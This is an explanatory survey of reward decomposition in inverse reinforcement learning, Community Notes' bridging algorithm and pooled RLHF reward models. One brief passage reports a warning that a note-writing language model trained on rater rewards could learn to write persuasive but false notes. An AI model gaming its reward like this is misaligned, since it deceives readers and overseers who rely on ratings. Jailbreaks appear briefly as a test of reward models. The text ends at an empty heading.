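A constraint marks an act as allowed or forbidden, but much of what people have in common is a matter of degree. Most drivers dislike braking hard, for example, yet will do it rather than miss an exit. A reward can express this, because it gives each action a value that a person can trade off against others. Several methods therefore split each demonstrator's reward into two parts:

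person's reward = shared reward + personal reward

Each part assigns a value to every action in every situation. A system trained on the sum of the shared part and one person's part would imitate that person, while a system trained on the shared part alone would pursue only what the demonstrators have in common. This may be a goal, as with table tennis players who all want to return the ball but hit it differently, or a way of behaving, as with drivers who have different destinations but drive in similar ways.

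### Three ways to return a ball

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, proposed a method called Multi-Style Reward Distillation. It models the reward behind each style i as:

reward for style i = task reward + αᵢ × style reward i

The constant αᵢ sets how much the style counts. The learner knows which style each demonstration shows but not the rewards, which it infers by repeating these steps:

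1. For each style, a policy program makes its own attempts at the task.
2. A reward program adjusts the task reward and the style reward so that the demonstrations score higher than the attempts.
3. The policy program practises to earn more of the combined reward.

A penalty in step 2 keeps the style rewards small. Suppose the demonstrations of every style send the ball over the net. Crediting this in each style reward would incur the penalty every time, so the penalty favors crediting it once in the task reward. The method assumes that all demonstrators are close to optimal at the task and care more about the task than about their style.

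Chen and colleagues first tested their method on simulated robots whose true rewards they knew. One robot balanced a pole on a cart in 20 styles, such as letting the pole lean slightly to the left or right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. For a robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.89, respectively. The style rewards for the pole were less accurate, averaging a correlation of 0.78, but 16 of the 20 were highest for the style they were meant to describe.

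For the table tennis test, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls from an automatic feeder. They used three strokes (push, slice and topspin), each with forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls. It did best with topspin, returning 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for the students' successful returns and 1.28 after the researchers altered the recordings to make the returns fail.

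The researchers chose the strokes, and every student performed all three after watching a video of each. They kept only recordings in which the return succeeded and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. The "style" here is therefore a technique that anyone can be told to use. The researchers separated the aim of returning the ball from the technique, but they did not try to separate one student's habits from another's.

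### Demonstrators with limited ability

Beginners are rarely close to optimal. If every demonstrator returns the ball weakly, a method that assumes they are experts may infer that weak returns are part of the goal. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) addresses this with REPRESENT, a method that keeps the same sum of shared and personal rewards but adds two earlier stages.

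The method first learns a rough reward and policy for each style. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions and fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the fall in its score. Finally, it trains the task and style rewards together to match these curves. The trained rewards can therefore distinguish better behaviour from worse, and can give a higher score to behaviour that is better than anything the demonstrators did. An extra training term pushes the style rewards to differ from one another.

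Xue, Chen and Gombolay deliberately stopped training their simulated demonstrators early, so that none performed very well. The table shows how closely the learned task reward correlated with the true one:

| Simulated robot | REPRESENT | Multi-Style Reward Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Running robot | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Double pendulum | 1.00 | −0.30 |

A running robot trained on REPRESENT's task reward scored 3,540, compared with an average of 1,208 for its demonstrators. The hopping robot scored 1,692, compared with 1,393 for its demonstrators.

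In the only test with human demonstrators, people used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm and move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The best possible score was zero. The demonstrations scored −123 and −174 for the two styles, and policies that kept those styles scored −122 and −169. A policy trained on the task reward alone scored −106, so most of the improvement came from giving up the demonstrators' styles.

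Random noise is a reasonable model of an unsteady hand, but a worse model of a mistake that a person makes every time. If all the beginners hit the ball too late, the rough reward will probably favour late hits. Adding noise would then disrupt the late hits and lower the score, so late hits would look like good play.

Other researchers supply the missing information about skill directly. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can reliably estimate skill from varied demonstrations without an outside judgment of their quality. They used 300 demonstrations, each labelled good, okay or bad, in which six people steered a simulated robot to fit a square nut onto a peg. They trained a program on the labelled demonstrations from three people and used it to choose 50 of the 150 demonstrations by the other three. Of those 50, 39 were good, compared with 18 in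 a random selection. A robot trained on the program's choices succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the random selection and 46% for only good demonstrations.

With three people in the training half, one person's habits could still be mistaken for quality. The method also relies on the labelers' definition of "good", and Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between high and low quality can depend on a demonstrator's style.

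### GRID: learning what agents with different goals share

Chen's and Xue's groups wanted robots that could both perform the task and reproduce each style. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, focus mainly on the shared part. Their example is a robot at a crossing, where pedestrians walk in different directions but all obey the signal. Their method, General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), aims to teach a newcomer what everyone does regardless of their goals.

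GRID receives a list of what each agent did in each situation and how much reward the agent got for it. It therefore only has to split the rewards, whereas the earlier methods also had to infer them. One neural network calculates the shared part from the situation and the action. A second network calculates the personal part from the same information plus a personal code, which is one or two numbers that represent the agent. Training adjusts the networks and the codes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

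reconstruction loss = (shared part + personal part − actual reward)²

emphasis loss = −exp(shared part) / [exp(shared part) + exp(personal part)]

embedding loss = average squared error of a third network's guess at the personal code

total loss = reconstruction loss + 0.05 × emphasis loss + 0.1 × embedding loss

The reconstruction loss makes the two parts add up to the reward the agent received. The emphasis loss is lower when the shared part is larger. For example, it is −0.88 if the shared part is 2 and the personal part is 0, and −0.12 if these values are swapped. Without the emphasis loss, the personal network could reproduce the whole reward by itself, because it has all the information the shared network has. Chang and colleagues also make the personal network much smaller, which limits how much it can represent.

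The embedding loss makes the personal code affect the reward. The third network must predict the code from the situation, the action and the predicted total reward, which is possible only if agents with different codes have different rewards.

The first test used three invented reward functions: cos(x) + x, cos(x) and cos(x) − x. GRID put the cosine wave, shifted up or down by a constant, into the shared part and the three straight lines into the personal parts.

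The second test used an 8 × 8 map in a simplified version of Minecraft. One agent collected wood, another stone and the third diamonds, and all three lost reward for stepping on lava. GRID's shared part marked the lava as bad, and each personal part marked the places where that agent could collect its material. The records included agents at the start of their training, when they still behaved almost at random. GRID could therefore learn the penalty from agents that stepped on lava, whereas the methods that infer constraints have to rely on the fact that no agent goes there.

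### Driving without a favourite lane

The third test used a driving simulator with four lanes, numbered 0 to 3. All three agents received a reward of up to 1.0 for high speed and lost 0.5 for a crash. Each also received 0.1 for driving in its own favourite lane, which was lane 0, 1 or 2. Chang and colleagues then trained a new agent on GRID's shared part and compared it with direct imitation of the three agents and with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method that Chen and colleagues also used for comparison. The scores count only the true shared reward, averaged over 50 runs.

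| Method | Score | Steps driven | Time in lanes 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 19%, 29%, 30%, 22% |
| Direct imitation | 29.8 | 31.7 | 24%, 36%, 26%, 15% |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 28.8 | 30.4 | 22%, 38%, 29%, 12% |

GRID's agent used the lanes most evenly. Its lane use had an entropy of 1.98, compared with 1.93 for direct imitation, where 2 means equal time in all four lanes. Its higher total reward came from driving for longer, since it earned slightly less per step than the imitator (about 0.92 versus 0.94).

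The agents then learned to prefer lane 3, which none of the demonstrators had favoured. This training rewarded only the choice of lane, so the agents had to retain what they already knew about speed and safety. GRID's agent scored 34.9 and the imitator 29.9. An agent that had first learned to prefer lane 0 scored 34.0, within the margin of error of GRID's result, so a single wrong preference was apparently easier to overcome than a mixture of three.

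These comparisons favour GRID, because it had the demonstrators' rewards and its agent could practise in the simulator, while direct imitation only copied recorded actions. A closer comparison would be an agent trained on the plain average of the three rewards. That average keeps the speed reward and crash penalty in full but includes only 0.03 for each favourite lane, so the agent might also drive well and use the lanes fairly evenly. In the cosine test, the straight lines cancel out and the average is exactly cos(x). Averaging would do worse in the lava world, where the shared part would keep a third of every material's value.

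### Many ways to split the same reward

Suppose drivers A, B and C value a certain action at 3, 2 and 1. At least three splits fit these values:

| | Shared part | A's part | B's part | C's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second split | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Third split | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second split adds 1 to the first split's shared part and subtracts 1 from every personal part. Each driver's total stays the same, so no amount of observing the drivers could show which split is right. The shared part is not identifiable without a further assumption.

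If the added 1 is the same for every action in every situation, the shared part still ranks the actions in the same order, but the added 1 can change what an agent does if it can end the task early. The agents in the driving test earned about 0.9 per step. If a shift lowered this by 2, each step would earn about −1.1, and an agent would earn more by crashing at once than by driving on. Chang and colleagues therefore rescale the shared part to run from −1 to 1 before they train an agent on it.

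A shift that differs between situations matters more. All three simulated drivers value speed at 1.0. That value could belong to the shared part or appear separately in each personal part. In the second case, an agent trained on the shared part would be indifferent to speed.

Chang and colleagues changed GRID's design in the cosine test, making the personal network as large as the shared one and removing the emphasis loss. The shared part became zero everywhere, and the personal parts reproduced each reward in full. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the larger personal network, some of the cosine appeared in both parts. The rewards were the same each time, so the design determined how much of them counted as shared.

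GRID is designed to assign as much of the reward as possible to the shared part. Its emphasis loss averages −0.85 for the first split in the table and −0.98 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second. A penalty on the size of the personal parts, like the one in Multi-Style Reward Distillation, selects the first split because its personal parts are smaller. The size of the shared part therefore depends partly on modelling choices and cannot by itself measure how much people have in common.

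An assumption about how people differ can make the split unique. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a similar sum in data from many related sources, such as the revenue of a chain's shops, in *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity*. They prove that only one split is possible if, for each coefficient, fewer than half of the sources depart from the shared value. The shared value is then the one that most sources have.

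The same reasoning works for the lava world, where all the agents have the same penalty for lava and only one agent wants each material. It fails for drivers A, B and C, who all have different values, and for the cosine test, where two of the three agents depart from the cosine. Also, if two of the three simulated drivers had preferred lane 1, this rule would have put that taste into the shared part and given the third driver a personal dislike of the lane.

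Another solution is to give the learner one of the two parts. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm the reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, so it only had to infer a "common-sense" reward shared by all tasks. In one experiment, this shared reward was for moving at a certain speed. The inferred reward had a correlation of 0.18 with the true one when the learner saw only one task, and 0.88 on an unseen task after it had learned from several. Like Kim and colleagues' robots, which had to infer maze walls, the learner needed varied tasks even though it knew what each demonstrator wanted.

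### Shared desires and missing rewards

The behaviours that agents share, which Chang and colleagues describe as norms of the environment, are not necessarily norms. In their driving test, the shared part of the reward is mainly for speed, which has twice the weight of the crash penalty. If every demonstrator enjoyed breaking the speed limit, the shared part would reward speeding, and an agent trained on it would speed too. The lava penalty is not a norm by Bicchieri's test either, since an agent has reason to avoid lava whatever the others expect. GRID is given no information about expectations, so it cannot apply that test.

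A norm can also end up in the personal part. If only lorry drivers must keep out of the fast lane, the split may record this as a personal dislike of that lane.

GRID's tests also used rewards supplied by the simulator, which a study of people would not have. The researchers had built each agent's reward by adding a shared part and a personal part, so the model was bound to fit. Real preferences may not be a simple sum of the two. For example, one driver may enjoy speed only on an empty road, while another enjoys it only when overtaking.

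Real drivers' rewards would have to be inferred from their behaviour, which adds another ambiguity. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain that raising a reward now and lowering it later can leave the best behaviour unchanged. For example, if drivers have no preference for earlier rewards, a bonus of 5 for entering a roundabout and a penalty of 5 for leaving it would not affect anyone's route. Under certain conditions, observing experts in different environments can determine the reward except for an unknown constant, but this result assumes that all the experts have the same reward. Chang and colleagues leave inferring the shared and personal parts from behaviour alone to future work.

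### Looking for personal rewards in real ratings

Chatbot ratings can be used to test the split on people, since a useful personal part should help predict a person's future choices. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted one shared reward, plus a personal adjustment for each rater, to choices between pairs of chatbot answers from two collections of ratings, PRISM and Community Alignment.

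For 200 people in Community Alignment, the shared part predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model the researchers started from. Removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The adjustments did not help even for the people with the most ratings. For new raters, learning an adjustment from five choices reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, because the adjustment mostly fitted noise. Personal adjustments had no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

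The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. With simulated raters who often wanted opposite things, a single shared reward predicted 52% of choices and each rater's own reward predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, and prediction accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The raters may still have had stable preferences that were too weak for the method to detect, or that its numerical summaries of the answers missed. About a third of new choices in Community Alignment remained unpredicted. Repeat ratings from the same people would help show how many of these choices reflect a lasting preference.

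## Community Notes: finding agreement among raters who usually disagree

Eldagla and colleagues gained almost nothing by adjusting a reward model to each person who rates chatbots. People who rate fact-checks on X (formerly Twitter) divide much more predictably, and Community Notes uses that division. Users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, usually with a link to a source. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

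### Separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, set out the model. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

This is the sum used for the driving examiners, with the interaction term replaced by a single product, the rater's viewpoint times the note's. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so the product raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The program searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without any information about anyone's politics. People who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. In practice, negative numbers mostly correspond to the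 political left and positive ones to the right.

In this invented example, 32 equally lenient people rate two notes. One note disputes a claim about taxes, and the other points out that a photo is ten years old. Twenty-four raters have a viewpoint of −1, and the other eight have a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.2.

| | Helpful ratings from the 24 on the left | Helpful ratings from the 8 on the right | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
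|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax note | 24 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Photo note | 18 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

A majority vote would treat the two notes the same. To reproduce the tax note's ratings, the model has to predict 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right. It gives the note a helpfulness of 0.30, which brings the prediction for both camps to 0.5, and a viewpoint of −0.50, which adds 0.5 for the left and subtracts 0.5 for the right. The two camps rate the photo note equally, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness accounts for all of its rating above the mean.

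The difference arises because three-quarters of the raters belong to one camp. With 16 raters from each side, the tax note's average would have been 0.5, and a plain average would have separated the notes just as well. The correction is useful on X because contributors choose what to rate and often see notes on posts by people they follow.

### Why common approval gets the heavier penalty

The table shows the best fit without any penalties. The actual program minimises this total, which also penalises large numbers:

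sum over all ratings of [(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (overall mean² + leniency² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)]

The penalties matter most when the ratings fit more than one explanation. Suppose only the 24 people on the left have rated a new note, and all of them call it helpful, which puts their ratings 0.8 above the mean. The note may appeal to everyone or only to the left, and any split of the 0.8 between helpfulness and viewpoint fits the ratings equally well. The drivers' rewards had the same identifiability problem. GRID resolved it by making the shared part as large as possible, while the penalties in Community Notes favor a smaller one.

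Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the model minimizes its loss by attributing about 0.65 to viewpoint and 0.13 to helpfulness. If both penalties were 0.03, each part would get about 0.39. If the penalties were swapped, helpfulness would get 0.65, and a note that nobody on the right had seen would pass the publication threshold of 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one. In the earlier example, the penalties reduce the tax note's helpfulness to 0.26 and the photo note's to 0.46, so only the photo note passes.

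### What the notes did to readers' beliefs

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who did not take part in the programme. They showed some people a potentially misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A separate group said whether the note was helpful.

In a December 2021 experiment with 7,387 participants, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the older rule, which required at least 84% of raters to call a note helpful, reduced agreement by 22%. The model's notes scored higher for helpfulness than notes chosen by the baseline methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans.

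The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's 41% may include some luck. A new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 is a fairer test of the model. In that survey, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. Overall, 64% of users found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. The April survey did not include notes chosen by the older rule, so only the December survey provides evidence that bridging works better than requiring a large majority.

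The notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether its claim was right. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. In a later experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

### The current rule

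A note must still reach a helpfulness of 0.40 to be published, but X has added other conditions. A note needs at least five ratings, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least four helpful ratings must come from each side of the viewpoint scale. A new contributor's ratings count only after the first ten, according to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*. The official documentation, as amended in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), sets a higher helpfulness threshold when unexpectedly many people whose viewpoint would normally favour a note mark it as incorrect.

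Few notes meet these conditions. Of 1.85 million notes in the public data from January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful". The other 88.1% needed more ratings.

### Manufactured agreement

The program infers viewpoints from rating histories, so a coordinated group could try to look like people from different camps. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, simulated this with the public data and found that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could cross the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. Among notes in the lowest quarter, the figure was at most 1%, and no note that already counted as "not helpful" could cross it. Some of the 10.7% may have been accurate notes that had low scores because they lacked support.

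The simulation covered only the core model. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors. If a note's score from these ratings differs too much from its score from all ratings, the note stays hidden. This makes manipulation harder because a group cannot choose which notes X will ask its accounts to rate.

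Organised groups have also tried to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a conspiracy account that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this account and another. The timing suggests the appeal worked, although a visible note also attracts new ratings from people outside any campaign.

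### Judging raters by how predictable they are

Community Notes also has to decide whose ratings to trust. In the 2022 version, the program first gave each note a provisional status, then dropped raters who had matched that status less than 66% of the time, along with some unsuccessful note writers. These filters removed about half of all raters. Like Dawid and Skene's error tables, this approach can count a consistent minority view as poor judgment. It also gives raters a reason to guess how others will rate. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to build a record of agreement with final outcomes before they can write notes.

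*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people adapted to this rule. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between how they rated a note and how well its viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

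Twitter changed owners that October and made the notes visible to all its American users, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift. Existing raters shifted more than people who joined later, as the conformity explanation predicts, but they had also experienced the other changes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are:

1. Fit the model and subtract each predicted rating from the actual one.
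2. Calculate the variance of these remainders for each rater.
3. Estimate the notes' helpfulness again, weighting each rater by 1/variance.

If one rater is typically 0.1 away from the prediction and another 0.3, their variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so the first rater gets nine times the weight. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, because the leniency and viewpoint terms already account for consistent disagreement. In tests on ratings not used to fit the model, this method predicted better than the one X used.

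Predictability is still a poor guide to how carefully someone rates. A person who rates by party without reading the notes might be extremely predictable, while a thoughtful rater who sometimes disagrees with their own side would look erratic. Predicting ratings accurately also does not establish that the notes are true.

### Training AI systems to write notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose that language models write notes while only humans rate them. The models would then learn from the ratings through reinforcement learning from community feedback, the paper's variant of RLHF. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft. The program would use these predictions to calculate the draft's expected helpfulness term, which would serve as the reward.

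Suppose the reward model predicts ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.3 from the right for one draft, and 0.7 from both for a second. With 24 raters on the left and eight on the right, the first draft has the higher average, at 0.75 versus 0.70. At the midpoint between the camps, the first draft scores 0.60 and the second still scores 0.70, so a reward based on bridging favours the second.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or adopt a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, and giving human raters AI tools to check claims.

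AI systems already write many of the notes, which go through the same human rating process as notes written by people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined data from September 2025 to March 2026, and 27 AI accounts had enrolled by the end of that period. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant bots.

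Ratings can influence these systems without retraining them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, describe a quota that depends on how often an AI writer's notes succeed. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest revisions.

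*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right gave more positive ratings to notes written by language models than to notes written by people. This shows that the model-written notes have broad appeal, but persuasive notes could achieve that even if they were inaccurate.

### True but divisive notes

An accurate note can go unpublished because one side dislikes what it implies. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that about half of the notes on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes about political events often went unpublished. *Request a Note* (2025) likewise found lower helpfulness scores for notes on political and scientific topics. A note's unpublished status alone therefore does not show whether the note is false, badly written, divisive or short of ratings.

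Agreement across camps is better evidence of a shared standard than a majority within one camp. For example, *Request a Note* found that notes citing politically neutral websites tended to score higher and divide raters less, which suggests that people on both sides value such sources. But both camps can share a mistake. And if raters try to keep their privileges by giving the answer they expect from others, their agreement may be closer to pluralistic ignorance than to a shared standard.

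### Divisions that one axis misses

The helpfulness term is the approval that the viewpoint term doesn't explain, so it depends on which divisions the model can represent. Suppose 16 people on the left and 16 on the right rate a note about cycling law. Each group includes 12 drivers, who all find the note helpful, and four cyclists, who all find it unhelpful. Both groups give it an average of 0.75, so on a left-right axis its helpfulness term is 0.55 before penalties, the same as the photo note's. On a driver-cyclist axis, it would be 0.30, like the tax note's.

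Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis in 2022, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more axes as the data grew. X still uses one, and Selvam and colleagues explain that further axes might capture differences in writing style, tone or humour. A note might then need support from both people who enjoy jokes and people who don't. X also runs separate models for some regions and topics, and the axis in each can reflect a different main division among raters. That could help with a topic that divides drivers from cyclists, provided X has defined the topic and enough cyclists rate the notes.

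## Pooled feedback for chatbots: what one reward model does with conflicting annotators

Community Notes records who gave each rating and uses this to estimate raters' viewpoints. Developers who train a chatbot with RLHF usually fit a single reward model to many annotators' choices between pairs of answers, without tracking who made each choice. The chatbot's behaviour therefore depends on how the reward model handles disagreement between annotators.

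### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen by the annotator. A lead of 1 point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

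Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, whose raters came from 75 countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. Almost anyone who knew the facts would agree, so a vote for Zuma would probably be a mistake.

The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as chance variation around scores that everyone shares. If half the annotators always prefer bullet points and the other half always prefer paragraphs, the model will give both formats the same score, just as it would if nobody cared about the format.

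### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the model that learns from it. An annotator's identity is hidden context if the developer does not give the model the annotators' names. The annotators' instructions are also hidden context if they differ between annotators and the data do not record them.

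Their main example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Poorer students may need this information to find out that they can afford college. Suppose answer A mentions the grant and answer B covers something else. In this invented version, 80% of annotators prefer B by 1 point and 20% prefer A by 10 points:

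average advantage of A = (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2 points

Mean utility therefore favours A. But the annotators report only which answer they prefer, so the 10 points do not enter the calculation. B wins 80% of the comparisons, so the pooled model gives it a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, the lead that predicts an 80% share.

If the minority preferred A by only 2 points, the average would favour B by 0.4, yet the choices and the reward model would be the same. This is another identifiability problem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how options rank by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

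The example assumes that annotators always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices instead followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the richer students would choose B only 73% of the time, but B would still win 58% of all comparisons and rank higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. With more than two answers, the model therefore does not simply follow the majority.

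The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. Suppose that A won more often than B overall, but that its score was no higher. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third answer and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total could not be higher than B's, which contradicts the actual totals, so A must have the higher score.

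This result assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can assign scores with complete freedom. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
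| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B and to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known feature of the Borda count, which favours consensus options and can fail to pick an option that beats every rival head to head. Here the effect may be welcome, because 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have ranked first with 60% of the votes. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

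Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60 people who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

A later theoretical paper, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), cites a proof that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. It also cites a result that large groups of annotators almost certainly have cyclical preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the answer with the highest Borda count represents such a group poorly.

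Mean utility is not obviously a better target. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands. Averaging utilities requires one person's 10 points to mean the same as another's, but according to *PEBS* (2026), annotators use a 0–100 scale in different ways.

### Predicting a spread of scores

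Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

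Comparisons can reveal the spread because an answer that divides people will lose to some poor answers and beat some good ones. In a simulation, everyone agreed on the value of most options, but half valued the top fifth at double and the other half valued it at zero. The method correctly predicted wide spreads for that top fifth. However, the formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, even though the same annotator judges both.

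The researchers then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed the halves without telling the model which instruction applied, and measured the effect of hidden context with:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

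A lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest r² for the mixture, but a single r² means little, since 0.53 is the result for the mixture in one version and for the harmlessness data in the other.

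A predicted spread can also make a reward model more cautious. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st percentile of about −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2. A developer who ranks answers by this low end would choose the second. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

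| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal spread, ranked by low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical spread, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
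| Categorical spread, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their score range worked because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on these prompts, which gives the harmful answers a wide spread. The same rule would penalise a joke that some people love and others find silly. The spread does not show whether a disagreement is about a norm or a taste, or even whether it comes from different people, different instructions or different occasions.

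More direct information about single answers may help estimate the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements the comparisons with labels on individual answers. In its simulation, a model with two such labels per answer recovered the means and the spreads best.

### A reward model for each annotator

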